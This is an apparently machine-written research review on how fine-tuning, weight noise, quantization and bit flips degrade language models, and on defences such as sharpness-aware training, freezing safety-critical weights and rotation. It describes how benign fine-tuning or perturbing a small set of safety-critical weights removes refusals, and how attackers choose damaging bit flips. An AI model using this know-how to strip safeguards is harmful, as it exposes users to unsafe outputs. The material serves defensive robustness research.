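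Random noise doesn't selectively damage safety in this way. In the basin experiments of Chen and colleagues, only Mistral had a narrow safety basin, and they suggest that fine-tuning may remove its refusals more easily. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the one for basic language ability and wider than the one for coding. If fine-tuning acted like random noise, these two models should lose some coding ability before they stopped refusing harmful requests.

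### Why fine-tuning is not random

The fine-tuning loss is measured only on the new examples. Answering ordinary instructions takes grammar, knowledge and reasoning, so a change that badly damaged these would raise the loss, and training would tend to undo it. The examples contain no harmful requests, so forgetting how to refuse them does not raise the loss. Every example also shows the model doing what the user asked, which tends to make it more compliant. The damage is still usually between that of random noise and the worst case, because training does not optimize for damage.

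Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B. For each, they took the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights, rescaled it to the same length as their random noise, and tested models with weights at points along that direction.

| Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuned model | Result along that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the original training data | The developers' own later version, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | Much like random noise, with safety intact inside the basin |
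| Ordinary instructions | One pass through Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers | A narrower basin with steeper sides |
| Harmful | Ten training steps | Safety collapsed quickly, while general, mathematics and coding scores held up |

In the last case, the model quickly learned to begin its answers by agreeing to the request. This is a small change in behaviour, which may be why the model's other abilities did not change.

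The rescaled lines can extend far past the fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can move the weights less than a thousandth as far as the random noise does. The curves therefore show how the directions differ, but not how much damage each fine-tuning run did.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

In an early result, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that one pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset raised Llama-2-7B's share of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%.

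Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found larger effects in newer models. They trained all the weights of two instruction-tuned models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. Training on 100 examples took about 25 steps.

| Model | Measure | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
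| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe answers | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU accuracy | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unsafe answers | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU accuracy | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |

After 100 examples, Llama had lost about three quarters of its safe answers but less than a third of its lead over guessing on MMLU. Qwen had lost about 60% of its safe answers and 9% of its lead. After 5,000 examples, Llama's general ability had also suffered, and its MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

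Extra safety training gave little protection against later fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on 256 or about 10,000 extra refusals, and neither version then gave unsafe answers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the two versions gave unsafe answers 85.7% and 59.6% of the time, respectively.

These results could mean only that models easily forget whatever they learned last, since safety training comes after pretraining and is much shorter. To check this, Guo and colleagues also trained the models on science questions and facts from news articles before the 100 Alpaca examples. Most of these comparisons are weak. For example, Llama's science score fell from 92.6 to 90.9 during the extra science training, so it had no newly learned skill to lose. The most informative case is Qwen on the news questions, where training raised the score from 32.1 to 39.4 and the Alpaca examples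 lowered it only to 37.9. Qwen kept about four fifths of its gain, which suggests that refusals are more fragile than some other recent learning.

The choice of examples affects how much fine-tuning damages safety, but careful selection didn't prevent the damage. Guo and colleagues used two ranking methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples least likely to shift the weights in a way that reduces safety. In five of six comparisons, fine-tuning on these examples did less harm than fine-tuning on a random selection, but the models still gave unsafe answers 53% to 71% of the time.

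Similar losses occur in models that take speech as input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless audio, selected for its similarity to harmful data, raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. The models could still detect harmful requests but stopped refusing them. Guo and colleagues consider it an open question whether much larger models are equally fragile.

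### Do refusals depend on a small set of weights?

Weiwei Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, scored every weight by how much it is likely to affect safety. They let S(θ) be the average probability that a second model, acting as judge, considers the answers to harmful requests safe. The score of weight i is

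ESIᵢ = |σ(θᵢ) × ∂S/∂θᵢ|

The derivative gives the effect of a small change to the weight, and σ(θᵢ), a standard deviation estimated from the trained model, represents how far fine-tuning is likely to move it. WAG instead multiplies the gradient by the weight itself. A model's answer normally has no derivative because the model chooses whole tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore replace each chosen token with a weighted mixture of tokens, which changes smoothly with the model's weights, and pass that mixture to the judge.

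The scores were tested by adding Gaussian noise to only the highest-scoring weights. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench's harmful requests that the models then carried out in full.

| Model | No noise | Random 1% of weights | Top 0.1% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.3 | 15.6 | 42.4 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 16.2 | 16.9 | 44.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.0 | 13.4 | 26.3 | 37.1 |
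| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1 | 21.2 | 53.5 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.1 | 9.4 | 27.6 | 33.1 |

On Llama-3-8B, the best of four older scoring methods reached only 37.6% with the same share of weights. But one percent of this model is still 80 million weights, so its refusals don't depend on just a few weights, as Llama-7B's language ability does on its super weight.

Qi and colleagues report no general-ability scores for the noisy models. But a model that could only produce nonsense couldn't carry out a request in full, so the noise must have left much of their ability intact. Earlier work points to the same conclusion. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Max Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Boyi Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a particular 3% of the weights made safety collapse, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

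Researchers agree less about where the important weights are. Qi and colleagues found many of them in the middle layers of ordinary transformers, especially in the matrices that compute attention values, but found them mostly in the MLP blocks of late layers in mixtures of experts. Guo and colleagues instead point to the last layers of Llama, an ordinary transformer. They argue that the model still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning, but its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal.

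After training on 100 Alpaca examples, a measure of curvature for refusals rose 11.2-fold in the last down-projection, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. This measure uses the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed refusal, which is close to zero when the model is almost certain to refuse and grows when it isn't. These two main results are therefore weaker evidence for that location than they appear, because the rise could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

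In the other experiment, Guo and colleagues copied the residual stream after the last layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the answer begins. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. But after the last layer, the model does little more than convert the residual stream into token scores, so the copied values would largely determine the output wherever the damage had occurred. Their measurements from earlier layers are more informative. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal rose sooner and ended higher.

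### How fine-tuning reaches sensitive directions

If refusals depend on only a few of the billions of directions in which a model's weights can move, an unrelated change should, like random noise, barely move the weights along them. Max Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can begin this way and still move the weights along those directions later, because the gradient's direction changes as the weights change.

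A made-up fine-tuning loss with two parameters, −u − 0.1uv, shows how training can start in a direction that doesn't affect refusals and still weaken them. Changing u has no effect on refusals, but moving v away from zero in either direction weakens them. Training starts at u = v = 0, where the loss slopes only along u. As u grows, the second term creates a slope along v as well. After a short time t, u has moved by about t and v by about 0.05t². If the harm to refusals is proportional to v², it grows as t⁴, so training for twice as long does 16 times as much harm.

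Max Springer and colleagues prove that the harm grows at least this fast early in training if sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, the first gradient has little component along them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss couples the gradient to those directions. The theory could explain why fine-tuning on the examples that seemed to conflict least with safety still removed refusals. It doesn't establish how common or strong the coupling is in real models, and the researchers think measuring the curvature currently takes too much computation.

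They did test whether overlap with the sensitive directions predicts harm. For a weight change δ, their overlap score is an estimate of δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher matrix for a set of safe answers. The score separated most of the datasets that made the models more harmful from those that did little damage when they trained all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, but not when they used LoRA. The experiment supports the idea of sensitive directions, but it doesn't test the drift or the fourth-power law because the score uses the finished weight change.

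### The case for distributed safety

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that affect only safety in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and extracted the main directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along those directions.

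Changes along these directions improved mathematics more than equally large changes along random ones when the training data was mathematics, and made the model more harmful when the data was harmful. When Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers and then removed the part of the change along the main directions, mathematics scores and harmfulness fell together. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced overlapping activations. The researchers conclude that safety is entangled with general learning and that filtering out directions can't protect it without a similar loss of usefulness.

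This doesn't contradict the noise experiment, because weights can be critical to refusals and also do other work. Qi and colleagues show that sensitivity is concentrated, but not that the sensitive weights serve only safety. Ponkshe and colleagues show that the main directions of safety training aren't specific to safety. Their test could miss important weights scattered across a matrix, since these needn't line up with any of its main directions. It also doesn't cover nonlinear ways of separating safety from other abilities.

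The removal test also edits a weight change after training has finished. If developers instead freeze the sensitive weights before training, the model can learn the task by adjusting other weights. Whether this works depends more on having enough other weights to adjust than on whether safety has weights of its own.

### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues tried this by training only the 10% of weights with the lowest safety scores. The results below, in percent, are for Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on GSM8K mathematics problems. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests.

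| Weights trained | GSM8K accuracy | HarmBench requests carried out | WildJailbreak requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 15.0 | 30.5 |
| Random 10% | 77.8 | 26.1 | 47.1 |
| 10% with the lowest scores | 78.0 | 15.6 | 32.3 |

The model learned as much mathematics as it did when the weights to train were chosen at random, and it kept nearly all its refusals. Across three models and three tasks, harmful compliance rose by at most 1.1 points on HarmBench and 2.0 on WildJailbreak, slightly more than the "within 1%" in the abstract. Because the method froze 90% of the weights, the results don't show whether freezing only the critical 1% would be enough. They also don't show how much less a model learns this way than when every weight is trained, since every method compared trained 10%.

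Adjusting the critical weights can also add safety to a model that lacks it. Qi and colleagues trained the top-scoring 1% of weights in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on refusals for 100 steps. The share of HarmBench requests the model carried out fell from 72.4% to 7.2%, compared with 6.0% after training every weight and 61.2% after training a random 1%. In similar tests on other models, training only the top-scoring weights kept general ability close to its original level, while training every weight lowered it. Training only the super weights of OLMo-1B had ruined that model, but Qi and colleagues trained thousands of times as many weights, at a fifth of the learning rate.

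Methods that limit the change without identifying any critical weights can work too. Guo and colleagues repeated their Alpaca experiment with LoRA and with ASAM, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. These are the resulting percentages of unsafe answers:

| Method | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 examples | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
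| All weights, ordinary training | 75.4 | 71.2 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| ASAM | 63.3 | 68.5 | 32.7 | 60.3 |
| LoRA | 2.4 | 44.8 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

LoRA protected both models' refusals well at first, but Llama had lost much of the benefit after 5,000 examples. LoRA also preserved general knowledge. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored 65.3% on MMLU with LoRA and 28.0% with ordinary training. But the benchmarks in this comparison don't measure how well the models learned from the Alpaca data, and a method can protect refusals just because the model learns less.

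A softer alternative to freezing the critical weights is to penalise changes to them. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraining the weights alone is not enough, because it doesn't control how the activations change, and proposes constraining both.

Developers can also repair a model's safety after fine-tuning. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on 10 refusals eliminated unsafe answers, and 50 refusals were enough after 5,000 examples. Llama's scores on tests of general ability mostly changed by less than four points, though one version lost 10.6 points on BoolQ. The model chooses among given answers in these tests, so they wouldn't measure whether the repaired model had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

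## What makes a network more robust to parameter changes?

Freezing the weights behind a model's refusals protects those weights during fine-tuning, but people who pretrain a model rarely know how others will later change it. They can prepare it for many kinds of change by training it differently. Other methods transform the weights after training, or find and repair damage.

### Training on the worst nearby point

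Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) tries to keep the loss low everywhere within a distance ρ of the weights, not just at the weights themselves. Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights θ.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg/|g|, and compute the gradient there.
3. Return to θ and take an ordinary training step using the second gradient.

This takes two gradient computations per step instead of one, so it roughly doubles the cost of training.

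The small network w₂ ReLU(w₁x), used earlier to illustrate rescaling, shows how SAM finds flatter places. It fits its one training example whenever w₁w₂ = 1, and the loss is flattest where both weights are 1. Suppose w₁ is 10 and training keeps overshooting, so that w₂ jumps between 0.11 and 0.09. With ρ = 0.05, the gradients for w₁ are:

| w₂ | Ordinary gradient for w₁ | SAM gradient for w₁ |
|---|---|---|
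| 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.096 |
| 0.09 | −0.009 | −0.024 |
| Sum of the two | 0.002 | 0.072 |

The gradient for w₁ is the network's error times w₂, and a positive gradient makes training lower w₁. In ordinary training, the gradients from the two steps nearly cancel. SAM's uphill move enlarges the error from 0.1 to 0.6 on both sides, but it raises w₂ to 0.16 on one side and lowers it to 0.04 on the other, so the gradients cancel much less. Over the two steps, SAM therefore pushes w₁ towards the flat region 36 times as hard as ordinary training does.

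### Training under random noise

Noise training replaces the uphill move with a random one. At each step, it adds Gaussian noise to the weights, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This needs only one gradient per step. For the same small network, the average loss under noise is

½(w₁w₂ − 1)² + ½σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + ½σ⁴

At a perfect fit, the second term is ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian, so training lowers both the loss and the trace. With σ = 0.1, the best weights are both about 0.995 and their product is 0.99. The network fits its example slightly less well but is less sensitive to changes in its weights.

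Chen and colleagues pretrained their 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model in this way, with σ = 0.01 and the other settings unchanged. The loss fell more slowly at first than in ordinary training, but the gap narrowed. The finished model had a much wider basin. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it kept more of its earlier performance than models pretrained with Adam, SAM or a form of dropout.

They propose that the damage from Gaussian noise is an upper limit on the damage from well-intentioned fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. This can't hold for changes of equal length, because in their own tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the direction of Alpaca fine-tuning did more harm than random directions. If the limit holds for GPT-2, it is probably because fine-tuning usually moves the weights much less than the noise does. Noise with σ = 0.01 moves 127 million weights a Euclidean distance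 of about 113.

### Sharpness-aware pretraining

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested SAM over a wider range of training lengths. They pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens, using either AdamW or SAM, and fine-tuned them on five datasets at many learning rates. They then compared models that had learned the new task equally well, since a model could otherwise seem to forget less only because it had learned less.

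In the 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on general text by about 0.5 if the model had been pretrained with AdamW and 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM. The gap between the two optimizers grew with the length of pretraining. It was smallest when the model was fine-tuned on a set of instructions, which probably resembled the pretraining text more than the other fine-tuning datasets did.

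SAM models forgot less than AdamW models even when Watts and colleagues compared checkpoints with the same pretraining loss. The researchers matched the loss because SAM often ended pretraining with a slightly higher one, so it might have helped only by slowing training, much as stopping early would. The SAM models were also more robust to other changes. After 24 billion tokens, rounding the parameters to four bits raised the loss by 0.14 in the AdamW model and 0.08 in the SAM model. In the longest runs, rounding did a third to a half as much harm after SAM, and Gaussian noise showed the same pattern.

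Because much of the sensitivity seems to arise while the learning rate falls, Watts and colleagues next used SAM only for that phase, the last 10% of training. This added about 10% to the cost instead of 100% and kept much of the benefit. They then took OLMo-2-1B, which its developers had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and continued training it on 50 billion more with AdamW or SAM. The SAM version scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks before any further change (42.9 against 43.2) but lost less afterwards:

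| Later change to OLMo-2-1B | Reduction in the lost score with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Four-bit rounding | 40% |

The paper contradicts itself about a fourth dataset, on music. In its results section, it describes the SAM model as more robust on all four, but in its conclusion, it says that SAM did not reduce forgetting on music.

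Lower curvature explains at least part of the benefit. In the 60-million-parameter models, SAM lowered the curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. The quadratic formula usually overestimated how much fine-tuning would raise the loss, so its estimate was a rough upper bound on forgetting, and lowering the curvature lowered that bound. The bound was far above the actual loss in the AdamW models with the longest training. For strong random noise on GPT-2, however, the formula underestimated the effect.

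### Large errors and analog chips

Some experimental chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory device and do the arithmetic with currents. These analog chips could save a lot of energy, but circuit noise, manufacturing differences and drift change every weight. Developers prepare networks for these chips by adding noise during training, usually the kind they expect from the hardware.

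Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, questioned whether the two should match. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter (a group of weights that the network applies across the image), so that training could not reduce the noise's effect just by enlarging the weights. The table gives some of their results as percentages of correct answers.

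| Training method | No noise | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 77.2 | 72.0 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 80.3 | 79.1 | 76.8 | 66.5 | 52.9 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.8 | 72.3 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 50.9 | 19.0 |
| Noise of 0.05 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 70.4 | 56.6 |
| Noise of 0.08 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 61.4 |

At every test noise level, the best noise-trained network had been trained with stronger noise than the test used. Jacobson and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the noisy test loss that has two parts. Stronger training noise raises the first part, the noisy training loss, but lowers the second, which covers the gap between training and new images. The limit can therefore be lowest when the training noise is stronger than the test noise. On a second image dataset, the networks fitted the training images best when the two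 noise levels matched, so the advantage of stronger training noise came from better performance on new images.

Training with SAM gave the highest accuracy under weak noise, and training with noise gave the highest accuracy under strong noise. But SAM led under weak noise because its network was more accurate before any noise was added. Noise of 0.02 lowered the accuracy of the network trained using SAM with ρ = 0.3 by about 1.2 points, and that of the network trained with noise of 0.05 by about 1.0 point.

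Training with ρ = 0.8 was worse than ordinary training at every noise level, even though a larger ρ should have prepared the network for stronger noise. Jacobson and colleagues found that SAM's gradients became very small during training, especially in the early passes through the data. Long uphill steps quickly steer the weights into a flat region, where small gradients stall training before it reaches a low loss. The loss rises less steeply along random steps than along uphill ones, so the problem is milder in noise training.

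One remedy was to start training with no perturbation and increase it over time. When the perturbation grew with the square of elapsed training time, accuracy under noise of 0.07 rose from 61.4% to 65.3% for noise training and from 53.6% to 60.2% for SAM, using the best settings in each case. The best radius for SAM rose from 0.3 to 1.0.

Jacobson and colleagues then simulated two kinds of analog memory, resistive and flash. In resistive memory, where errors were about ten times larger than in flash, accuracy was 65.6% with ordinary training, 68.4% with the best constant SAM radius, and 74.3% with noise training that used a growing perturbation. In flash memory, SAM with a growing perturbation did best, at 80.8%, compared with 79.3% for ordinary training. But the ordinary network also scored 79.3% without errors, so the flash result isn't evidence of robustness. The simulations used an image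 classifier, so they don't show how well a language model would run on such a chip.

### Learning rates and step sizes

Developers can also flatten the loss without computing extra gradients, by raising the learning rate or shortening its final decay. In the 60-million-parameter models of Watts and colleagues, four-bit rounding did less damage as the peak learning rate rose, up to the highest they tried, which was ten times the rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss. Spending 20% of training on the decay gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the models kept most of their ability during fine-tuning when the decay took only 5%, the shortest they tried. Choosing these settings by pretraining loss alone therefore gives a more sensitive model.

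A more elaborate rule sets the size of every step from the current loss and gradient. Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin (2026), in *A New Algorithmic Approach for Finding Flat Minima*, use the learning rate

η = 4e^(−κL) × L/|g|²

where κ is a constant that controls damping. On a parabola with curvature λ and a minimum of zero, L/|g|² is 1/(2λ), so without damping the rule gives 2/λ. A step of that size lands at the same height on the opposite side of the valley. As the weights bounce from side to side, they also drift along the valley towards flatter parts, much as SAM moved w₁ in the small network. The damping makes each bounce slightly smaller, so the loss still falls.

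When Caporali and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, the top Hessian eigenvalue fell from 1,475 to 27 with this rule and to 486 with AdamW. The rule's loss on held-out text was higher, at 3.28 against 3.18 for AdamW. The rule also needed a limit on step length. With looser limits, one of three runs moved away from the pretrained weights and became sharper.

### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging can replace learning-rate decay. At a constant learning rate, the weights keep bouncing across a valley in the loss, and the average of several saved copies is closer to the valley floor than most single copies. But the older copies also shift the average back towards an earlier stage of training.

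Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, analysed this compromise. They saved ten copies of each model, 500 steps apart. If the random part of each copy is independent of the others, their formulas give:

| How the ten copies count | Average age of the weights | Random variance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest counts | 0 steps | 100% |
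| Newer copies count more, in equal steps | 1,500 steps | 12.7% |
| All count equally | 2,250 steps | 10% |

The best way to average copies of a network's weights depends on how coarsely the weights are rounded afterwards. For OPT-125M, counting newer copies more heavily worked better at four bits, but counting all copies equally worked better at two. In the paper's theory, rounding to b bits adds an error proportional to 1/(2ᵇ − 1)², which is 25 times larger at two bits than at four. The error also grows with the squared length of the weight vector, which random variation increases. At two bits, the extra variation removed by equal averaging therefore matters more than the recent training progress it loses.

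The theory uses a simplified version of GPTQ and measures errors in each layer's output, not the loss of the whole model, but the experiments support its main prediction. In OPT-1.3B, an average chosen from Wang and colleagues' family of compromises also achieved lower perplexity than two learning-rate decay schedules when averaged over four-, three- and two-bit quantization, with the largest advantage at two bits. The method requires little more than extra storage for ten copies.

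### Training for a known format

Developers who know how they will round a model's weights can include the rounding in training. At each step, the software rounds a copy of the weights, computes the loss with that copy, and applies the gradient to the unrounded originals. A tiny change in an original weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the true gradient of the rounding step is almost always zero. The software instead passes the gradient through that step unchanged.

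If the permitted values are 0.25 apart, for example, a weight of 0.34 rounds to 0.25. Small updates accumulate in the unrounded weight until it passes 0.375, after which it rounds to 0.5. Meanwhile, the other weights adapt to the rounded value. GPTQ makes a similar adjustment after training, but only within one layer at a time, while quantization-aware training adjusts all the layers to lower the whole model's loss. This requires further training and enough memory for both the rounded and unrounded weights, and it prepares the model mainly for one set of permitted values.

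Rounding also does less harm when no outliers widen the gaps between permitted values. In 2025, Park and colleagues designed a pretraining method to keep outliers from forming. But removing outliers can't prevent all sensitivity to rounding. Pythia-160M kept becoming more sensitive even as its extreme weights became less extreme. A model without massive activations may also need another source for the constant they provide.

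### Spreading an outlier by rotation

After training, one can transform a layer's inputs and weights together so that no single weight multiplies an extreme input. With two inputs a and b, the transformation is

(a, b) → ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

Applying it to both the inputs and the weights leaves their product the same. Strictly speaking, this is a rotation combined with a reflection, but engineers call the whole family of such methods rotations. In this invented example, each of the last two columns gives the output error caused by an error of 0.1 in one weight:

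| | Inputs | Weights | Output | Error in first weight | Error in second weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Rotated | 4.38, 4.10 | 0.42, −0.28 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Changing the first weight now does less harm, and changing the second does more. With 4,096 inputs, repeated mixing can spread a single activation of 6 across all of them, so that it contributes only about 0.09 to each.

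Liu and Chen used this principle to build a defence against bit flips. They run sample text through the model and record each input's largest value. They then sort the inputs by this value and mix them in pairs over several rounds, with more rounds for the inputs with the largest peaks. Each round spreads an input over twice as many coordinates and divides its size by √2. They apply the matching transformation to the weights once, before rounding them to eight bits, and the model transforms its inputs as it runs.

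The defence was tested in 1,000 trials per model, each flipping a random 0.03% of the weight bits (about 15.7 million bits in Qwen2.5-7B). Without protection, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose above 100 in 3.4% of trials and reached 32,500 in the worst trial. With the defence, it never exceeded 8.43. QuaRot, an older rotation method for quantization that doesn't rank the inputs, did equally well, with a maximum of 8.39.

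The ranking mattered more when an attacker chose the bits. Liu and Chen used each defended model's gradients to search for the most damaging sequence of flips. Without protection, the eight models, which had 125 million to 14 billion parameters, passed a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. OPT-125M lasted 40 flips with QuaRot and 79 with the new method. Two other small models also lasted longer with the new method, and the remaining five survived 100 flips with either. After 100 chosen flips, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.3 with the ranking and about 181,000 when Liu and Chen assigned the same amount of mixing to inputs at random.

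An attacker who knows the rotation can still reproduce a damaging fault, but has to change far more bits. In one case, reproducing the effect of a single bit flip in Llama-2-7B took 12,197 flips. On an Nvidia H200 GPU, the defence made reading a prompt 5 to 14% slower and generating text up to 10% slower in the four models timed. The defence does not protect the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), the normalisation weights or the quantization scales.

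### Finding and repairing a damaged block

If a fault gets past these protections and error-correcting memory, an operator can look for the damaged part. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes one method for operators who have a clean copy of the model and another for those who don't.

If they have a clean copy, they run it and the corrupted model on the same inputs and find the block (one layer's attention and MLP) where the internal values begin to diverge. They then compare that block's components and finally its individual weights. Copying back the correct weights restored full accuracy in every case. An operator could instead reload the whole model, but moving that much data can be slow, and the stored copy may itself be partly corrupted.

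When no clean copy of the network is available, the method multiplies each block's contribution to the residual stream, one block at a time, by factors from 0.6 to 1.4 and records how the loss changes. Slightly reducing a healthy block's contribution has little effect, but reducing the damaged block's contribution lowers the loss, and increasing it raises the loss sharply. The method adds up the absolute changes in loss for each block and flags any block whose total is far above the others. It then removes that block's contribution and repeats the test to check for other damaged blocks.

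Karamat and colleagues flipped selected bits in eight-bit Llama models and measured accuracy on MMLU:

| Model | Before the fault | After the fault | Damaged block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

Recovery is possible because most models still work without a middle layer. Recovery is probably less complete than MMLU scores suggest, because losing layers harms those scores less than it harms open-ended writing. Karamat and colleagues also put none of their single-block faults in the first or last block, where removal would do the most harm.

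### Where protection does not carry over

| Method | Changes it has reduced the harm from | Main cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM throughout pretraining | four-bit rounding, random noise, fine-tuning | about twice the computation | 150 million parameters |
| SAM late in pretraining | four-bit rounding, fine-tuning | about 10% more computation if used for the last 10% | 1 billion |
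| Noise training, language model | random noise, fine-tuning | slower progress early in training | 127 million |
| Noise training, image classifier | strong noise, simulated analog errors | about two points of accuracy at the strongest setting | about 11 million |
| Higher learning rate or shorter decay | four-bit rounding, random noise, fine-tuning | higher pretraining loss | 60 million |
| Weight averaging | rounding to four, three or two bits | storage for ten copies | 1.3 billion |
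| Rotation | bit flips in eight-bit weights | up to 14% slower | 14 billion |
| Removing a damaged block | bit flips confined to one or two blocks | 10 to 13 points on MMLU | 8 billion |

Rotation protects against an error in one sensitive weight, but not against equal random errors in all the weights. In the two-input example, the squares of the two output errors add up to 0.36 before and after rotation, so independent noise on both weights does the same average damage in both cases. Rotation also preserves the distance between any two settings of the weights, so a model that forgets a lot when fine-tuning moves it a certain distance will forget as much when the same change is made in rotated coordinates.

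Flatter training, such as SAM or noise training, prepares a model for small changes to many weights, but not for a very large change to one. No realistic radius covers a flip of the highest exponent bit in bfloat16. Deleting a super weight is a smaller change, but in OLMo-1B it would still move the weights about four times as far as the radius of 0.05 that Watts and colleagues used. Finding out whether SAM helps would require deleting super weights from models trained with it.

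A defence designed for a few bit flips can do harm when there are many. Liu and Chen tested RADAR, which divides the weights into groups, checks each group for errors and suppresses any that fail. It delayed the collapse of several models when the flips were deliberately chosen. But when 0.03% of all bits were flipped at random, so many groups contained an error that suppressing them ruined all four models in every trial. Without RADAR, the same flips rarely ruined the models.

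A model that forgets less may still lose its refusals. Chen and colleagues argue that a wider basin should also limit the damage from harmful fine-tuning, but their GPT-2 model had no safety training, so they could not test whether refusals survive. The forgetting tests described here measure general ability, so a model could do well on all of them and still become unsafe.
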